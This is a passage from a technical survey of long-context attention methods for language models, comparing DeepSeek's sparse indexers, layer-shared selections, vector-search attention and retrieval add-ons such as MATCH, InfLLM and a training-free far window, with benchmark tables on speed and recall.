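Each token keeps its own key, so averaging can't hide a needle. But S is now 1, so the indexer computes as many scores per head as full attention would. DSA saves time only because the indexer's scores take less compute. The indexer usually has half as many heads as the main attention, with shorter vectors, and it can use 8-bit numbers.

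DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality compared with the model's full-attention predecessor. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, an experimental version with the same architecture scored four points higher than that predecessor.

### DeepSeek-V4 compresses the keys first

The next generation reduces the number of keys before the search begins. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about half of the layers replace every four tokens with one compressed entry, a learned weighted average over eight neighbouring tokens. The indexer's keys go through the same compression. For each token, the smaller model, V4-Flash, then selects the best 512 entries (equivalent to 2,048 tokens of text), and the larger V4-Pro selects 1,024 (4,096 tokens).

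Most of the other layers compress every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries without searching. A million tokens makes about 8,000 entries.

Each layer also keeps a window of the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, partly because a token can attend only to compressed entries completed before it and would otherwise miss its nearest neighbours. The model never reads the original keys and values of tokens outside this window. Exact recall of distant text therefore depends on how well a compressed entry preserves the details of the tokens it covers, whereas in DSA it depends only on selecting the right tokens.

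V4-Pro and V3.2 both have 61 layers and 64 indexer heads. V4-Pro computes about an eighth as many index scores because half as many layers have an indexer and each indexer scans a quarter as many keys. For a million-token context, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per new token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash, the estimates are 10% and 7%. The amount of searching for each new token still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

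### When the indexer becomes the bottleneck

Zan, Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan timed the two parts of a DSA layer during decoding (*LongCat Sparse Attention*, 2026). They decoded four texts at once on the company's own AI accelerators.

| Context length | Indexer (ms) | Reading 2,048 tokens (ms) | Indexer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.034 | 0.097 | 26% |
| 32K | 0.053 | 0.098 | 35% |
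| 128K | 0.154 | 0.100 | 61% |
| 256K | 0.302 | 0.102 | 75% |
| 1,024K | 0.930 | 0.102 | 90% |

Reading takes the same time at every context length, but the indexer takes longer as the context grows, and its time exceeds the reading time somewhere below 100K tokens. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that on different hardware the indexer's share of the time was similar, about two thirds at 128K tokens.

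The crossover would come even earlier if reading were efficient. The selected tokens are scattered through memory, and fetching them one by one uses only about 4.5% of the accelerator's achievable memory bandwidth. Zan and colleagues therefore reserve half of the 2,048 places for the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, which can be read as contiguous blocks. This made the attention step up to 1.26 times as fast in decoding and 1.69 times as fast in prefill, and long-context scores held up. When they reserved three quarters of the places, needle accuracy at 128K clearly fell.

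The fixed window also helps when the cache is in the server's main memory. With the window, 82% of what a step needs is already loaded from the previous step, up from 65%, which cuts reloading time from 54 to 30 microseconds per layer.

### Sharing selections between layers

Neighbouring layers tend to select similar tokens, so not every layer needs its own search. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the indexers in only some layers, and the others reuse the latest selection. In a 30-billion-parameter DSA model with 47 layers, keeping a quarter of the indexers cut the time to process a 200K-token prompt from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds and raised decoding speed from 58 to 86 tokens per second.

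Removing half of the indexers saved 5.8 seconds, and removing three quarters saved 8.8. Both figures imply that all the indexers together take between 11 and 12 seconds, or about 60% of total prefill time. Even if the search took no time, prefill would be only about 2.5 times as fast at this length.

The choice of which indexers to keep matters a great deal. Bai and colleagues compared keeping indexers at regular intervals with a search that removes them one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal raises the prediction error least. The table gives average scores on five long-context benchmarks, without retraining.

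| Indexers kept | At regular intervals | Chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| 1/2 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| 1/4 | 43.0 | 49.9 |
| 1/8 | 35.3 | 46.1 |

Retraining makes it less important which indexers are kept. If each remaining indexer learns to match the average attention of all the layers it serves, a model with a quarter of its indexers, kept at regular intervals, scores 50.6, compared with 51.0 for a model with all of them. GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model that uses DSA, scored 78.0 without retraining when the search chose which quarter to keep, compared with 78.4 for the original.

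Zan and colleagues are more cautious about sharing. With indexers trained for it, their model's needle accuracy in 128K-token texts was 96% when every two layers shared a selection, but 82% when every four did. Without that training, sharing between two layers gave only 70%. They suggest that IndexCache could share more because of differences in architecture and context length. An average over five benchmarks may also miss a loss that would show up in a demanding needle test.

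The measured overlap between layers also varies. Bai and colleagues report that adjacent layers share 70% to 100% of their selected tokens, while Zan and colleagues found 57%. Figures from Dilbaz and colleagues imply about 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41% for GLM-5. But overlap is a poor guide to how well a borrowed selection works, since the tokens that only one of the two layers selects usually carry little attention weight. In Zan and colleagues' model, a selection borrowed from the adjacent layer still covered 93% of the attention weight.

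Dilbaz and colleagues use the similarity to reduce delay instead. In a standard DSA layer, attention can't start until the indexer finishes. Their Multi-layer Indexer lets a layer read the tokens that the previous indexer selected while its own indexer runs to select tokens for a later layer. The number of scores stays the same, but attention spends much less time waiting. The method needs no retraining and can be combined with IndexCache.

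On DeepSeek-V3.2 at 128K tokens, overlapping the two steps made decoding 25% faster with all indexers kept. With half of the indexers, IndexCache alone made decoding 14% faster than the original model, and combining it with the overlap made it 30% faster. With a quarter, the gains were 23% and 32%. Accuracy stayed within a few points of IndexCache's. The benefit of overlapping fades when a server handles many short requests at once, because the two steps then compete for the same memory bandwidth.

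These gains are smaller than the indexers' two-thirds share suggests because that share covers only the attention part of a layer. IndexCache made decoding 31% faster when it kept only one indexer in 32, so the indexers account for roughly a quarter of total decoding time in this large model at 128K tokens.

### Finding the best scores without storing them all

The search can also run out of memory. DeepSeek's published reference code for V4 stores the separate score of every indexer head for every pair of token and compressed key before adding them up. With 64 heads, four bytes per score and a text of 65,536 tokens, this takes

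```
64 × 65,536 × 16,384 × 4 bytes   =   256 GiB
```

for a single layer, nearly twice the 140 GB of memory on an NVIDIA H200 graphics processor. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *StreamIndex*, avoid this by working in pieces. Their program scores one block of keys, adds up the heads at once, keeps the best 512 entries, and merges them with the best of the next block. The final selection is the same as if all the scores had been available together, because an index score depends only on the query and its own key. A softmax weight would depend on all the other keys as well.

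With randomly generated inputs of realistic size, the program handled 1,048,576 tokens in 6.21 GB of working memory. But it does not reduce the number of scores, and the search took 0.485 seconds at 131,072 tokens and 30.9 seconds at 1,048,576, about 64 times as long for eight times the text. V4-Flash has about 20 layers with an indexer, so at this speed a million-token prompt would need about ten minutes of search on one processor. DeepSeek's own indexer should be faster because it uses 4-bit numbers.

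### Searching in two stages

A program can score fewer tokens by first discarding most of the text with a rough search. Zan and colleagues divide the text into pages of 128 tokens and each page into 16 groups of eight. The average key of each group gives a rough score, and the ordinary indexer then scores every token in the 1,024 pages with the highest totals. The table gives the search time for 2,048 prompt tokens in one layer.

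| Context length | Every token scored (ms) | Two stages (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 128K | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| 256K | 48.0 | 32.7 |
| 512K | 96.1 | 37.5 |
| 1,024K | 192.7 | 46.9 |

The method is slower at 128K because the first stage keeps 1,024 pages of 128 tokens, which is the entire text. At 1,024K it is 4.1 times as fast. The first stage takes longer as the text grows, and it already takes 19 ms at 1,024K, so the speed-up cannot go far beyond tenfold.

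Averaging over eight tokens loses much less detail than averaging over 64. When the first stage scored eight-token averages and kept only 16K of 128K tokens, needle accuracy was 80%, compared with 82% when it scored every token separately. Accuracy was only 60% when it scored each group by an upper bound, as Quest does, possibly because bounds that are too high cause irrelevant groups to be selected instead of the right one.

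Together, the fixed window, selections shared between two layers and the two-stage search made prefill 1.4 to 3.6 times as fast as with plain DSA, and decoding 1.25 to 1.4 times as fast. The two-stage search sped up only prefill, and only from 256K tokens upwards. On HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, the resulting model averaged 59.0, compared with 58.5 for full attention.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a 40-layer model. Only eight layers have an active indexer, and the rest reuse selections or have just a window. Four of the indexers scan the whole text, and three of those four use keys compressed two to one. The last of the four also picks 2,048 blocks of eight positions, and the remaining four indexers search only these 16,384 positions, however long the text is.

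For each new token, the indexers compute about 2.5N scores with 32 heads, roughly a quarter of the work in V4-Flash. DeepSeek reports that computation per token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4K to a million tokens. That increase is small partly because the indexers use 4-bit numbers, and DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. At a million tokens, the indexers need about 11 billion multiplications, compared with about 16 billion for the model's active weights.

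Excluding the windows, the same model's stored cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 MiB for 1,048,576 tokens. A cache with Mistral's dimensions would take 128 GiB for the same number of tokens. DeepSeek also stopped keeping the windows' entries in long-term storage. When they are missing, the program recomputes them from the last 128 tokens, although an exact result would require one window of text per layer. This approximation barely affected the answers, which is consistent with the short effective reach of stacked windows.

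### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

All these methods still have at least one stage where the work is proportional to the length of the text. Search engines and recommendation systems avoid this problem in collections of millions of vectors by organising the vectors in advance. One common method groups similar keys into clusters. With 1,048,576 keys in 1,024 equal clusters, the search compares a query first with the 1,024 cluster centres and then with the keys in, say, the eight best clusters, computing 9,216 scores instead of more than a million. If the number of clusters grows like √N, so does the number of scores per query. Another method links each key to similar ones and follows the links towards better matches for the query.

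Neither method is certain to find the best keys. Attention makes the search harder because its queries and keys have different distributions, so a query may lie far from all the clusters. The program also has to build the index before it can save any computation.

In October 2026 Zharkov, Padaki and colleagues (2026), in *Attention via Black-Box Vector Search*, examined how to use such a search once it exists. Reading only the K best keys ignores the rest, whose small weights can add up to a large share. Their method, Softmax Lift, draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each key and ranks the keys by priority:

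```
priority       =   exp(q · k) / u
log priority   =   q · k − log u   =   (q, 1) · (k, −log u)
```

The second line shows that an ordinary vector search can find the keys with the highest priorities if each vector gets one extra entry. Each retrieved key then counts with its own weight or the highest priority among the keys not retrieved, whichever is larger. Suppose 1,000 keys all have weight 1 and the program retrieves 100. The highest priority not retrieved is about 10, so each retrieved key counts about ten times, and their total weight is about 1,000. If the search is exact, keeping the error to ε relative to the longest value vector takes on the order of 1/ε² keys, regardless of the length of the text.

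The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2 1B on 60 RULER examples of 128K tokens each. Each query attended to 128 retrieved keys, the latest 1,024 tokens, and the first token. The vector searches ran on a CPU.

| Method | RULER score | Response time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention on a graphics processor | 61.5 | 0.53 |
| Full attention on the CPU | 60.9 | 3.37 |
| Softmax Lift, exact search | 60.2 | 5.10 |
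| Softmax Lift, linked keys | 50.5 | 1.06 |
| Softmax Lift, clusters | 45.3 | 1.15 |
| Best keys only, linked keys | 23.4 | 1.54 |
| Best keys only, clusters | 18.9 | 1.40 |

At this length, the fastest approximate method took twice as long as full attention on the GPU and scored 11 points lower. But when both ran on the same CPU, it was three times as fast, so part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware.

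At a million tokens, with an eight-billion-parameter model, Softmax Lift with clusters took 0.52 seconds per token, compared with 1.70 for full attention on the graphics processor, but the score fell from 85.4 to 58.3. Exact search scored 83.3 but took 2.57 seconds per token. Zharkov and colleagues call these results preliminary, since they come from only eight examples. The timings also exclude building the index and the prefill of the document, which the model did with full attention. The result is promising for asking questions about a text that the model has already processed, but the method does not speed up the first pass through that text.

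### SubQ

Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, says it has solved the whole problem with SubQ, a model it introduced in May 2026. The company says SubQ selects tokens by their content and still matches the quality of full attention. According to The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, the company says SubQ can take in up to 12 times as much text as leading models. The company puts SubQ's cost on one long-context test at $8, compared with about $2,600 for Anthropic's top model.

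The first reactions were sceptical, and Subquadratic hired Appen, a firm that evaluates other companies' models. In Appen's tests, SubQ ran 56 times as fast as FlashAttention and scored 89.7% on a difficult coding benchmark, close to the best models. The cost comparison is Subquadratic's own. Subquadratic built the model by replacing the attention in an existing open-weight model, and only a handful of people had access to it when The Next Web reported on the tests. Will Depue, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks the company may have built something useful but sees no public evidence that it has overcome quadratic attention.

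A 56-fold speed-up at one length doesn't show that SubQ's search is subquadratic. The chunk example at the start computes 32 times fewer scores than full attention at a million tokens, yet its search is still quadratic. Timings at several lengths would be more informative. If SubQ's search is subquadratic, its prefill time on very long texts should grow clearly less than fourfold each time the text doubles. Needle tests at the same lengths would also need to show that it still finds the right tokens.

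## Can retrieval be added to a model that is already trained?

Designs such as HiLS and DeepSeek Sparse Attention learn to search during training. An existing model can be converted to such a design, but this takes a lot of further training. Hu and colleagues trained a 7B model on 50 billion more tokens to give it HiLS. A program can instead put retrieved text into the prompt, feed the stored keys and values of distant tokens into attention, or unmask distant positions that a separate search model has picked.

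### Retrieved text in the prompt

Retrieval into the prompt, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), works with any model because it doesn't change the model itself. In the usual procedure, described in *MemLLM* (2026), a retriever compares the question with an index of passage vectors and adds the few most similar passages to the question, and the model then reads the combined text. The passages usually come from an outside collection, but they can also come from the earlier part of a long document. Eight passages of 128 tokens take up a quarter of a 4,096-token window, so even a model with windowed attention in every layer can read them directly.

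Retrieval slows responses mainly during prefill, when the model processes the retrieved passages, because these often run to thousands of tokens while the answer is short. A server can save time by computing each passage's keys and values in advance and joining the stored caches, but then no passage has attended to the ones before it. To address this, Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?*, fine-tuned the model on joined caches and recomputed some of the entries. With inputs of 124K tokens, this scored 9.7 points higher on RULER than recomputation alone and produced the first token in a fifth of the time that full attention needed.

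### Stored keys and values: the early work

Ordinary RAG retrieves passages once, before the model begins its answer. Attention heads select from the context again for every token, and several early methods used the heads' own queries to search for passages.

In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) gave one layer of a 12-layer model a memory of up to 262K earlier keys and values. Each query in that layer retrieves the 32 entries that match it best, and each head uses a learned weight to combine the result with attention to the local text. They also added a 65K-token memory to a billion-parameter model that they had already trained without one. After fine-tuning for 4% of the original training time, this model had closed 85% of the perplexity gap to one trained with a memory from the start. The memory helped most with rare words, such as names, citations and function names.

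Bertsch, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *Unlimiformer*, needed no training at all. Their method is for encoder-decoder models, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. If h_d is the decoder's current vector and h_e the encoder's vector for an input token, the score of that token is

```
q · k   =   (h_d W_q) · (h_e W_k)   =   (h_d W_q W_kᵀ) · h_e
```

where W_q and W_k are the matrices that produce queries and keys. On the right-hand side, everything specific to a head or layer has moved to the query. The program can therefore store each h_e once and search the same index for all heads and layers. For a million tokens, this takes about 2 GB, compared with 128 GiB for a full cache with Mistral's dimensions. The saving depends on every decoder layer attending to the same encoder output. In a model like Mistral, each layer attends to its own streams, so one index can't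 serve them all.

Adding retrieval without further training helped only slightly. BART, a model that normally reads 1,024 tokens, summarised government reports averaging 9,600 tokens. With Unlimiformer, its score for word overlap with the reference summaries rose from 48.7 to 49.7. When the model was also trained with retrieval, the score reached 56.6.

*InfLLM* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added retrieval to models that have no separate encoder, without further training. It keeps the first 128 tokens and a 4K window readable and stores the rest in blocks of 128 tokens. Each block is represented by the four tokens whose keys scored highest on average against the queries of the tokens after them. InfLLM scores these representatives against the current queries and loads the highest-scoring blocks, 96 of them in the tests with Mistral. It treats every token outside the window as exactly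 one window length away, which avoids distances the model was not trained on.

InfLLM raised the average score of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which has full attention, from 25.2 to 57.7 on seven ∞-Bench tasks. The texts average 145K tokens, and the original model could process only 32K of them. Nearly all of the gain came from lookup tasks. The score for finding a key's value in a long list rose from 14.8 to 96.8, while question answering rose from 12.9 to 15.7 and summarisation did not improve.

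With InfLLM, Llama 3 8B scored only 5.0 on the same key lookup, while a version that other developers had fine-tuned on long texts scored 55.8 with the same number of loaded blocks. A training-free search uses queries and keys that the model learned for another purpose, and these apparently don't always suit searching.

Later methods of this type have also had mixed results. *ParisKV* (2026) compares several of them on LongBench-V2, which asks four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts. Qwen3-8B scored 33.6% with full attention and between 10.3% and 25.5% with five earlier retrieval methods. Guessing would score about 25%, so even with the best of the five, the model lost nearly all of its advantage over chance. These figures come from the developers of a competing method.

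### MATCH: a separate search model

In June 2026, Ma, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, handed the search to two small text models. Their method works as follows:

1. The program cuts the text into chunks of 128 tokens. An encoder with 22.6 million parameters turns each chunk into a vector.
2. The encoder also turns the text just before the current position into a vector. The program ranks the earlier chunks by their dot product with it.
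3. During prefill, the program searches only for the last 1,000 tokens or so of the prompt and updates the selection once per chunk. It changes the attention mask so that these tokens can read the best four or eight chunks as well as their window.
4. During generation, the program searches with the latest 64 tokens and with the latest 128, which gives 64 candidate chunks in total. A reranker with 568 million parameters then reads each candidate together with the search text and keeps the best four or eight.
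5. The language model runs the original tokens of those chunks through its layers again, alongside the current token, and attends to the resulting keys and values. It reuses them until the next search.

The encoder is fast because it processes each chunk only once, separately from the question. The reranker compares the question and chunk directly, which is more accurate but requires a separate run for every pair. Running the reranker during prefill could take up to four seconds, so Ma and colleagues use it only during generation. Removing it from generation too lowered one LongBench average from 37.0 to 35.7.

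Because of step 5, the windowed layers don't need to keep old keys and values. The program stores the text itself and recomputes the keys and values it needs. These are only approximate, presumably because the chunk is recomputed without all the text that originally came before it.

MATCH still requires further training, because the model has to learn to use chunks from outside its window. Ma and colleagues trained it on at least 64 billion tokens of general and long text, then on another 4 billion that included 1.5 billion tokens of needle-like examples. That is more than the HiLS conversion used, even though MATCH uses a ready-made search model.

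### What the synthetic tests measure

Ma and colleagues first trained four-layer models from scratch on three recall tasks, in which the model had to return the value that followed a given key earlier in the sequence. An answer counted only if the whole output was correct.

| Task | Window only | Window with MATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recall | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Recall with noise tokens | 83.5 | 96.6 |
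| Fuzzy recall, with keys and values of varying length | 10.3 | 72.6 |
| Average | 59.9 | 89.4 |

In another test, two-layer models with a 32-token window had to recall up to 64 pairs. On 512-token sequences, accuracy was near zero with the window alone and 97% to 100% with MATCH. Unmasking up to four random positions instead of using MATCH left accuracy at 2% or less.

None of these tests used the encoder or the reranker. The data were not natural language, so the program searched for an exact copy of the latest tokens, which finds the right passage when the key is repeated exactly. The results therefore show that a windowed model can learn to use a distant passage once the program has found it, but not that a text encoder would find it.

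### MATCH on documents, and against retrieval into the prompt

The tests on LongBench did use the full search system. Ma and colleagues used windowed attention in 80% or 50% of the layers of Qwen3-8B, a full-attention model, and also tested Phi-3 mini, which already has windowed attention in every layer. For comparison, they put the same retrieved chunks into the prompt and reported the best of several arrangements. The last three columns below average LongBench's four non-synthetic task types.

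| Model | Window only | Chunks in prompt | MATCH, 8 chunks | Window only, no synthetic tasks | Chunks in prompt, no synthetic tasks | MATCH, no synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 80% windowed | 34.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3, 50% windowed | 39.9 | 41.2 | 43.4 | 40.7 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Phi-3, all windowed | 23.6 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 28.5 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that MATCH mostly does as well as pasting retrieved passages into the prompt, or better. But the two methods score within about half a point of each other on questions, summaries and worked examples. Most of MATCH's lead with Qwen3 comes from the synthetic tasks, in which the model counts passages or identifies the one that matches a summary. A passage's position in the document matters in these tasks, and pasting the passage into the prompt loses that position, which may explain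 MATCH's lead on them.

InfLLM had a much larger advantage over retrieval into the prompt, but the comparison covered only artificial lookups. It scored 100% on passkeys, 96% on a similar number task and 97% on key-value pairs, compared with 89%, 65% and 13% when a seven-billion-parameter retriever fed passages into the prompt. A retriever trained on ordinary language has trouble distinguishing passages that differ only in arbitrary strings, whereas attention can match the strings directly. The evidence so far strongly supports retrieving inside attention for arbitrary strings, but gives only weak support for doing so with ordinary documents.

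MATCH's needle results are uneven too. With four chunks, it raised Qwen3's score on single needles in 128K-token texts from 47.0% to 80.7%, but lowered it at 64K from 90.0% to 84.7%. With several needles at 128K, the score rose only from 13.6% to 21.0%. FlexPrefill, a method that skips part of the attention computation in an unmodified Qwen3, averaged 75.2% on needle tests up to 64K tokens. MATCH's average was only slightly higher, at 76.4%, even though its training included needle examples.

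The efficiency gains are clearer. At 90K tokens, Qwen3 with MATCH took 4.98 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 15.88 for full attention and 4.62 for the windowed model without retrieval. It used 18.7 GiB of memory in total, compared with 27.7 for full attention. If the weights use 16 bits per number, they take up about 15 GiB in each case, so the remaining memory use fell from about 13 GiB to about 4.

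### Adding a far window without retraining

The method in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, November 2026) changes no weights. It works on Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on texts of up to 128K tokens, and on a version of Mistral 7B trained on texts of up to 32K. It relies on how RoPE marks distance.

RoPE splits a key of 128 numbers into 64 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. In this Mistral model, the fastest pair completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. Oskin found that the 15 slowest pairs supply 59% of the score between a query and a distant key, though they are only 23% of the pairs. These slow pairs hardly change when a key moves by a few thousand tokens, so the exact position of a distant key matters little. In 7,500 trials covering 25 ways of moving distant keys, including placing them all at the same position,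 Mistral recalled the hidden code every time. But recall fell to 21% when the key was placed 100K tokens back, far outside the trained range.

A program can therefore take a key from any position p and present it at a convenient slot s by rotating it by the difference:

```
key at slot s   =   R(s − p) × stored key
```

Here R(m) is the rotation that RoPE applies for m positions. In this way, a key from position 900,000 can appear at position 10,000, which is within the range both models can handle.

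The model reads the document with a window of about 8,192 tokens. As tokens leave the window, the program copies their keys and values to the server's main memory and never deletes them. The program also builds an index of unusual words. A word counts as unusual if its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability given the word frequencies so far, exceeds 15. A word made of three tokens that each account for one in 150 tokens would just qualify. For each unusual word, the index keeps the last 16 occurrences and the sentences around them.

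When a question arrives, the program looks up the question's unusual words, along with 32 rare words from the recent text. It ranks sentences by the total surprisal of the words they match and loads the best ones into a "far window" of 16,384 slots. These sentences typically take up 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, and the program fills the remaining slots with other older text. Each query can then attend to about 25,000 tokens, however long the document is.

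The model processes the question only after this. This order is crucial when the document contains similar passages. In one test with three decoys, the model found the right code in 53 of 56 trials when the fetched sentences were readable from the start of the question, and in none when they became readable just after the question's key word. For the same reason, if the model writes an unusual word during its answer, the program fetches the matching sentences and has the model process the question and the partial answer again. This takes 31 to 37 milliseconds.

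### How well the far window works

Oskin tested each case on 100 documents. The codes have seven digits. In the two-lookup questions, the model must first find a name and then the code that belongs to it. RULER scores are averages over its 13 tasks.

| Test | Model and length | Far window | Full attention | Recent window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code | Mistral, 32K | 99 | 99 | 18 |
| One code | Llama, 128K | 100 | 100 | 0 |
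| One of three codes | Mistral, 32K | 88 | 93 | 31 |
| One of three codes | Llama, 128K | 94 | 87 | 1 |
| Two lookups | Mistral, 32K | 66 | 91 | 0 |
| Two lookups | Llama, 128K | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| RULER | Mistral, 32K | 67.8 | 75.5 | 23.8 |
| RULER | Llama, 128K | 70.8 | 69.9 | 14.8 |

At a million tokens, both models still found the single code every time and picked the right code out of three at least 99 times. The extra slots alone do not explain these results, because Llama with a plain window of 24,576 tokens scored only 21.9 on RULER.

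The planted codes are especially easy for the method to find because each question repeats the unusual word that introduces its code. A passage that shares no word with the question is much harder to retrieve. RULER, which Oskin did not design, is a fairer test, but most of its tasks are needle tests too. Results from two models of similar size and design are also limited evidence for general claims.

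On an NVIDIA H200 graphics processor with a 128K-token document, the method read the document 1.85 times as fast as the same software with full attention, and generated text about 1.65 times as fast. At 32K tokens and below, reading was 6% to 9% slower than with full attention. The method read a million-token document in about two minutes. Full attention could not handle that length on this processor because the cache did not fit.

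### Training, memory and delay compared

| Route | Further training | Kept for distant text | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | None | Text and passage vectors | Prefill of the retrieved passages for each request |
| MATCH | About 68 billion tokens | Text and chunk vectors | Search, reranking and recomputation |
| InfLLM | None | All keys and values | Search and loading during reading and generation |
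| Oskin's far window | None | All keys and values, and a word index | About 0.2 seconds per question, plus any repeat passes |

With Mistral's dimensions, keys and values need about 65,000 times as much memory as the token IDs of the same text. Oskin kept only the 28 slowest pairs of each key and stored both keys and values at four bits per number. This cut the store to between a fifth and a quarter of its size without losing any codes in a small test, but the published program doesn't do it yet. MATCH avoids the large store in its windowed layers, but its Qwen3 versions keep some full-attention layers, whose cache still grows.

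Storing only text may also be possible without retraining. In a separate test, Oskin discarded the stored keys and values for the sentence containing the code and had the model recompute them from that sentence alone. The model recalled the code in all 46 trials, at lengths up to a million tokens. Oskin has not tested whether recomputed keys and values work as well as the originals when there are decoys.

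### When the search picks the wrong passage

If the search misses the right passage, the model can reach it only through any full-attention layers it has. Retrieving the wrong passages can also be worse than retrieving nothing. When Ma and colleagues replaced MATCH's search results with random chunks, the mostly windowed Qwen3 averaged 32.8 on LongBench, compared with 34.1 without retrieval. On the synthetic tasks, it scored 9.5, compared with 12.7 without retrieval.

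Passages that resemble the right one reduce accuracy more than random ones do. In one of Oskin's tests on Mistral, each document contained three decoys, and the model had to write an item's name before giving its code, so that the name would trigger the search. When the far window held only fetched sentences, the model gave the right code in 51 of 81 trials. When the program filled the empty slots with other older text, as it normally does, the number fell to 36. Keeping similar codes out of that text raised it to 45. The filler probably also contributes to Mistral's losses on RULER's two hardest decoy tasks, where the method scored 18 and 20 points below full attention.

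Both MATCH and Oskin's method can correct a bad first selection because they search again as the answer develops. Ordinary retrieval into the prompt keeps its first selection, although a developer can add further searches, which requires processing more text.

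## Which kinds of recall does retrieval restore, and which does it miss?

In most of the tests described so far, the model has to find one hidden number. Questions about a long text differ in how many distant passages the answer depends on, and in whether the words of the question can be used to find those passages. The examples in this table are about an imaginary maintenance log for a harbour.

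| Kind of question | Example | What the model has to read |
|---|---|---|
| One exact lookup | What is the code for gate 7? | One entry |
| Several lookups | What are the codes for gates 7, 12 and 30? | One entry per gate |
| Chain | What is the code for the gate that Alice repaired? | The repair entry, then the entry for that gate |
| No shared word | Which number opens the truck entrance? (The log has "code for the lorry gate".) | One entry, worded differently |
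| Count or summary | How many repairs were there? | Every repair entry |

If a retrieval method fetches 64 chunks of 64 tokens from a log of 131,072 tokens, each token can attend to 4,096 distant tokens, or about 3% of the text. That is easily enough to find the code of gate 7, since the chunk containing it only has to rank among the top 64 of 2,048. Looking up three gates takes three of those 64 chunks. Following the chain from Alice to the code takes only two, but the model has to search twice because the entry with the code doesn't mention Alice. For the truck entrance, the number of chunks hardly matters because retrieval depends on matching "truck" with "lorry".

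Retrieval can miss most of the repairs needed for a count, because it returns only 64 chunks. If the log reports 300 repairs in 300 different chunks, even a perfect search finds only 64 of them, about a fifth.

In principle, a model could get round this limit, because different layers and groups of heads can make their own selections. Thirty-two non-overlapping selections would cover the whole log. But heads that all search for repairs will tend to pick the same best-matching entries. The model could also keep a running tally as it reads, but if the question comes last, nothing prompts it to count repairs in advance.

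### One model, different tasks

Oskin's method adds a far window without retraining, and it picks sentences by their rare words instead of scoring chunks. The same weights ran with the far window, with full attention and with the recent window alone, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives the RULER scores by task, rounded to whole numbers. The first three rows average several tasks.

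| RULER task | Llama 128K, far window | Llama, full attention | Llama, recent only | Mistral 32K, far window | Mistral, full attention | Mistral, recent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 99 | 97 | 5 | 92 | 91 | 24 |
| One needle among decoys | 72 | 66 | 5 | 69 | 81 | 22 |
| Several numbers at once | 94 | 82 | 9 | 92 | 97 | 23 |
| Variable tracking | 62 | 82 | 14 | 78 | 89 | 26 |
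| Question answering, first task | 41 | 60 | 20 | 37 | 39 | 19 |
| Question answering, second task | 38 | 37 | 31 | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Ten most common words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Three most frequent words | 76 | 75 | 78 | 60 | 80 | 45 |

Retrieval restores lookup accuracy almost completely. With Llama, the far window beats full attention when the model has to return several numbers. A likely reason is that the model has far fewer irrelevant tokens to choose among. Retrieval restores variable tracking only in part, and the word-counting results need careful interpretation.

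### Several lookups and look-alikes

Retrieval can recall several facts almost as well as one, as long as each is easy to tell apart from the rest of the text. Decoys are harder to handle, because retrieval returns a limited number of chunks and can return ones that resemble the right chunk instead of the right chunk itself.

Kobayashi, Yamaguchi and Tokui (2026), in *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention*, tested this on two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without changing any weights. Their method groups tokens with similar keys into clusters of about 2,048, regardless of position in the text. Each token attends to the best-matching clusters, up to a sixteenth of the text. At 512K tokens, that limit is 32,768 tokens, far more than the roughly 2,000 that most trained designs use.

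On five of the harder RULER tasks, the 35B model averaged 84.2% at 512K tokens, compared with 84.4% for full attention in the same layers. The 4B model was one point behind full attention at 512K, but at a million tokens it scored 55.2% against full attention's 63.2%, losing accuracy mainly on the tasks with decoys. A published cluster from a haystack made up entirely of needles suggests why. It contained the leading digits of many different identifiers, and these tokens had nearly identical keys. If such tokens fill more clusters than the model is allowed to read, the cluster centres are little help in choosing the right ones.

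The larger model also had trouble with near-duplicates. In the eight-needle version of MRCR, a conversation contains eight almost identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. The 35B model nearly matched full attention at 128K tokens, scoring 0.844 out of 1 against 0.846, but fell behind at 512K, scoring 0.504 against 0.564.

### Chains need a new search at each step

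A model might in theory prepare for a chain while reading, by copying the gate's code into the entry about Alice's repair. Oskin tested for this and did not find it. The question matched only a passage that referred to a second passage, which held the answer. When both passages were far away, the model never produced the answer, even if it had read the document with full attention. So the model has to make the second lookup after the question arrives.

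Designs such as HiLS search again in each retrieval layer, so a later layer can look for the name that an earlier one found. A model that reuses one selection across several layers has fewer chances to do this. Methods that search for the question's words can search for the name only after the model writes it down.

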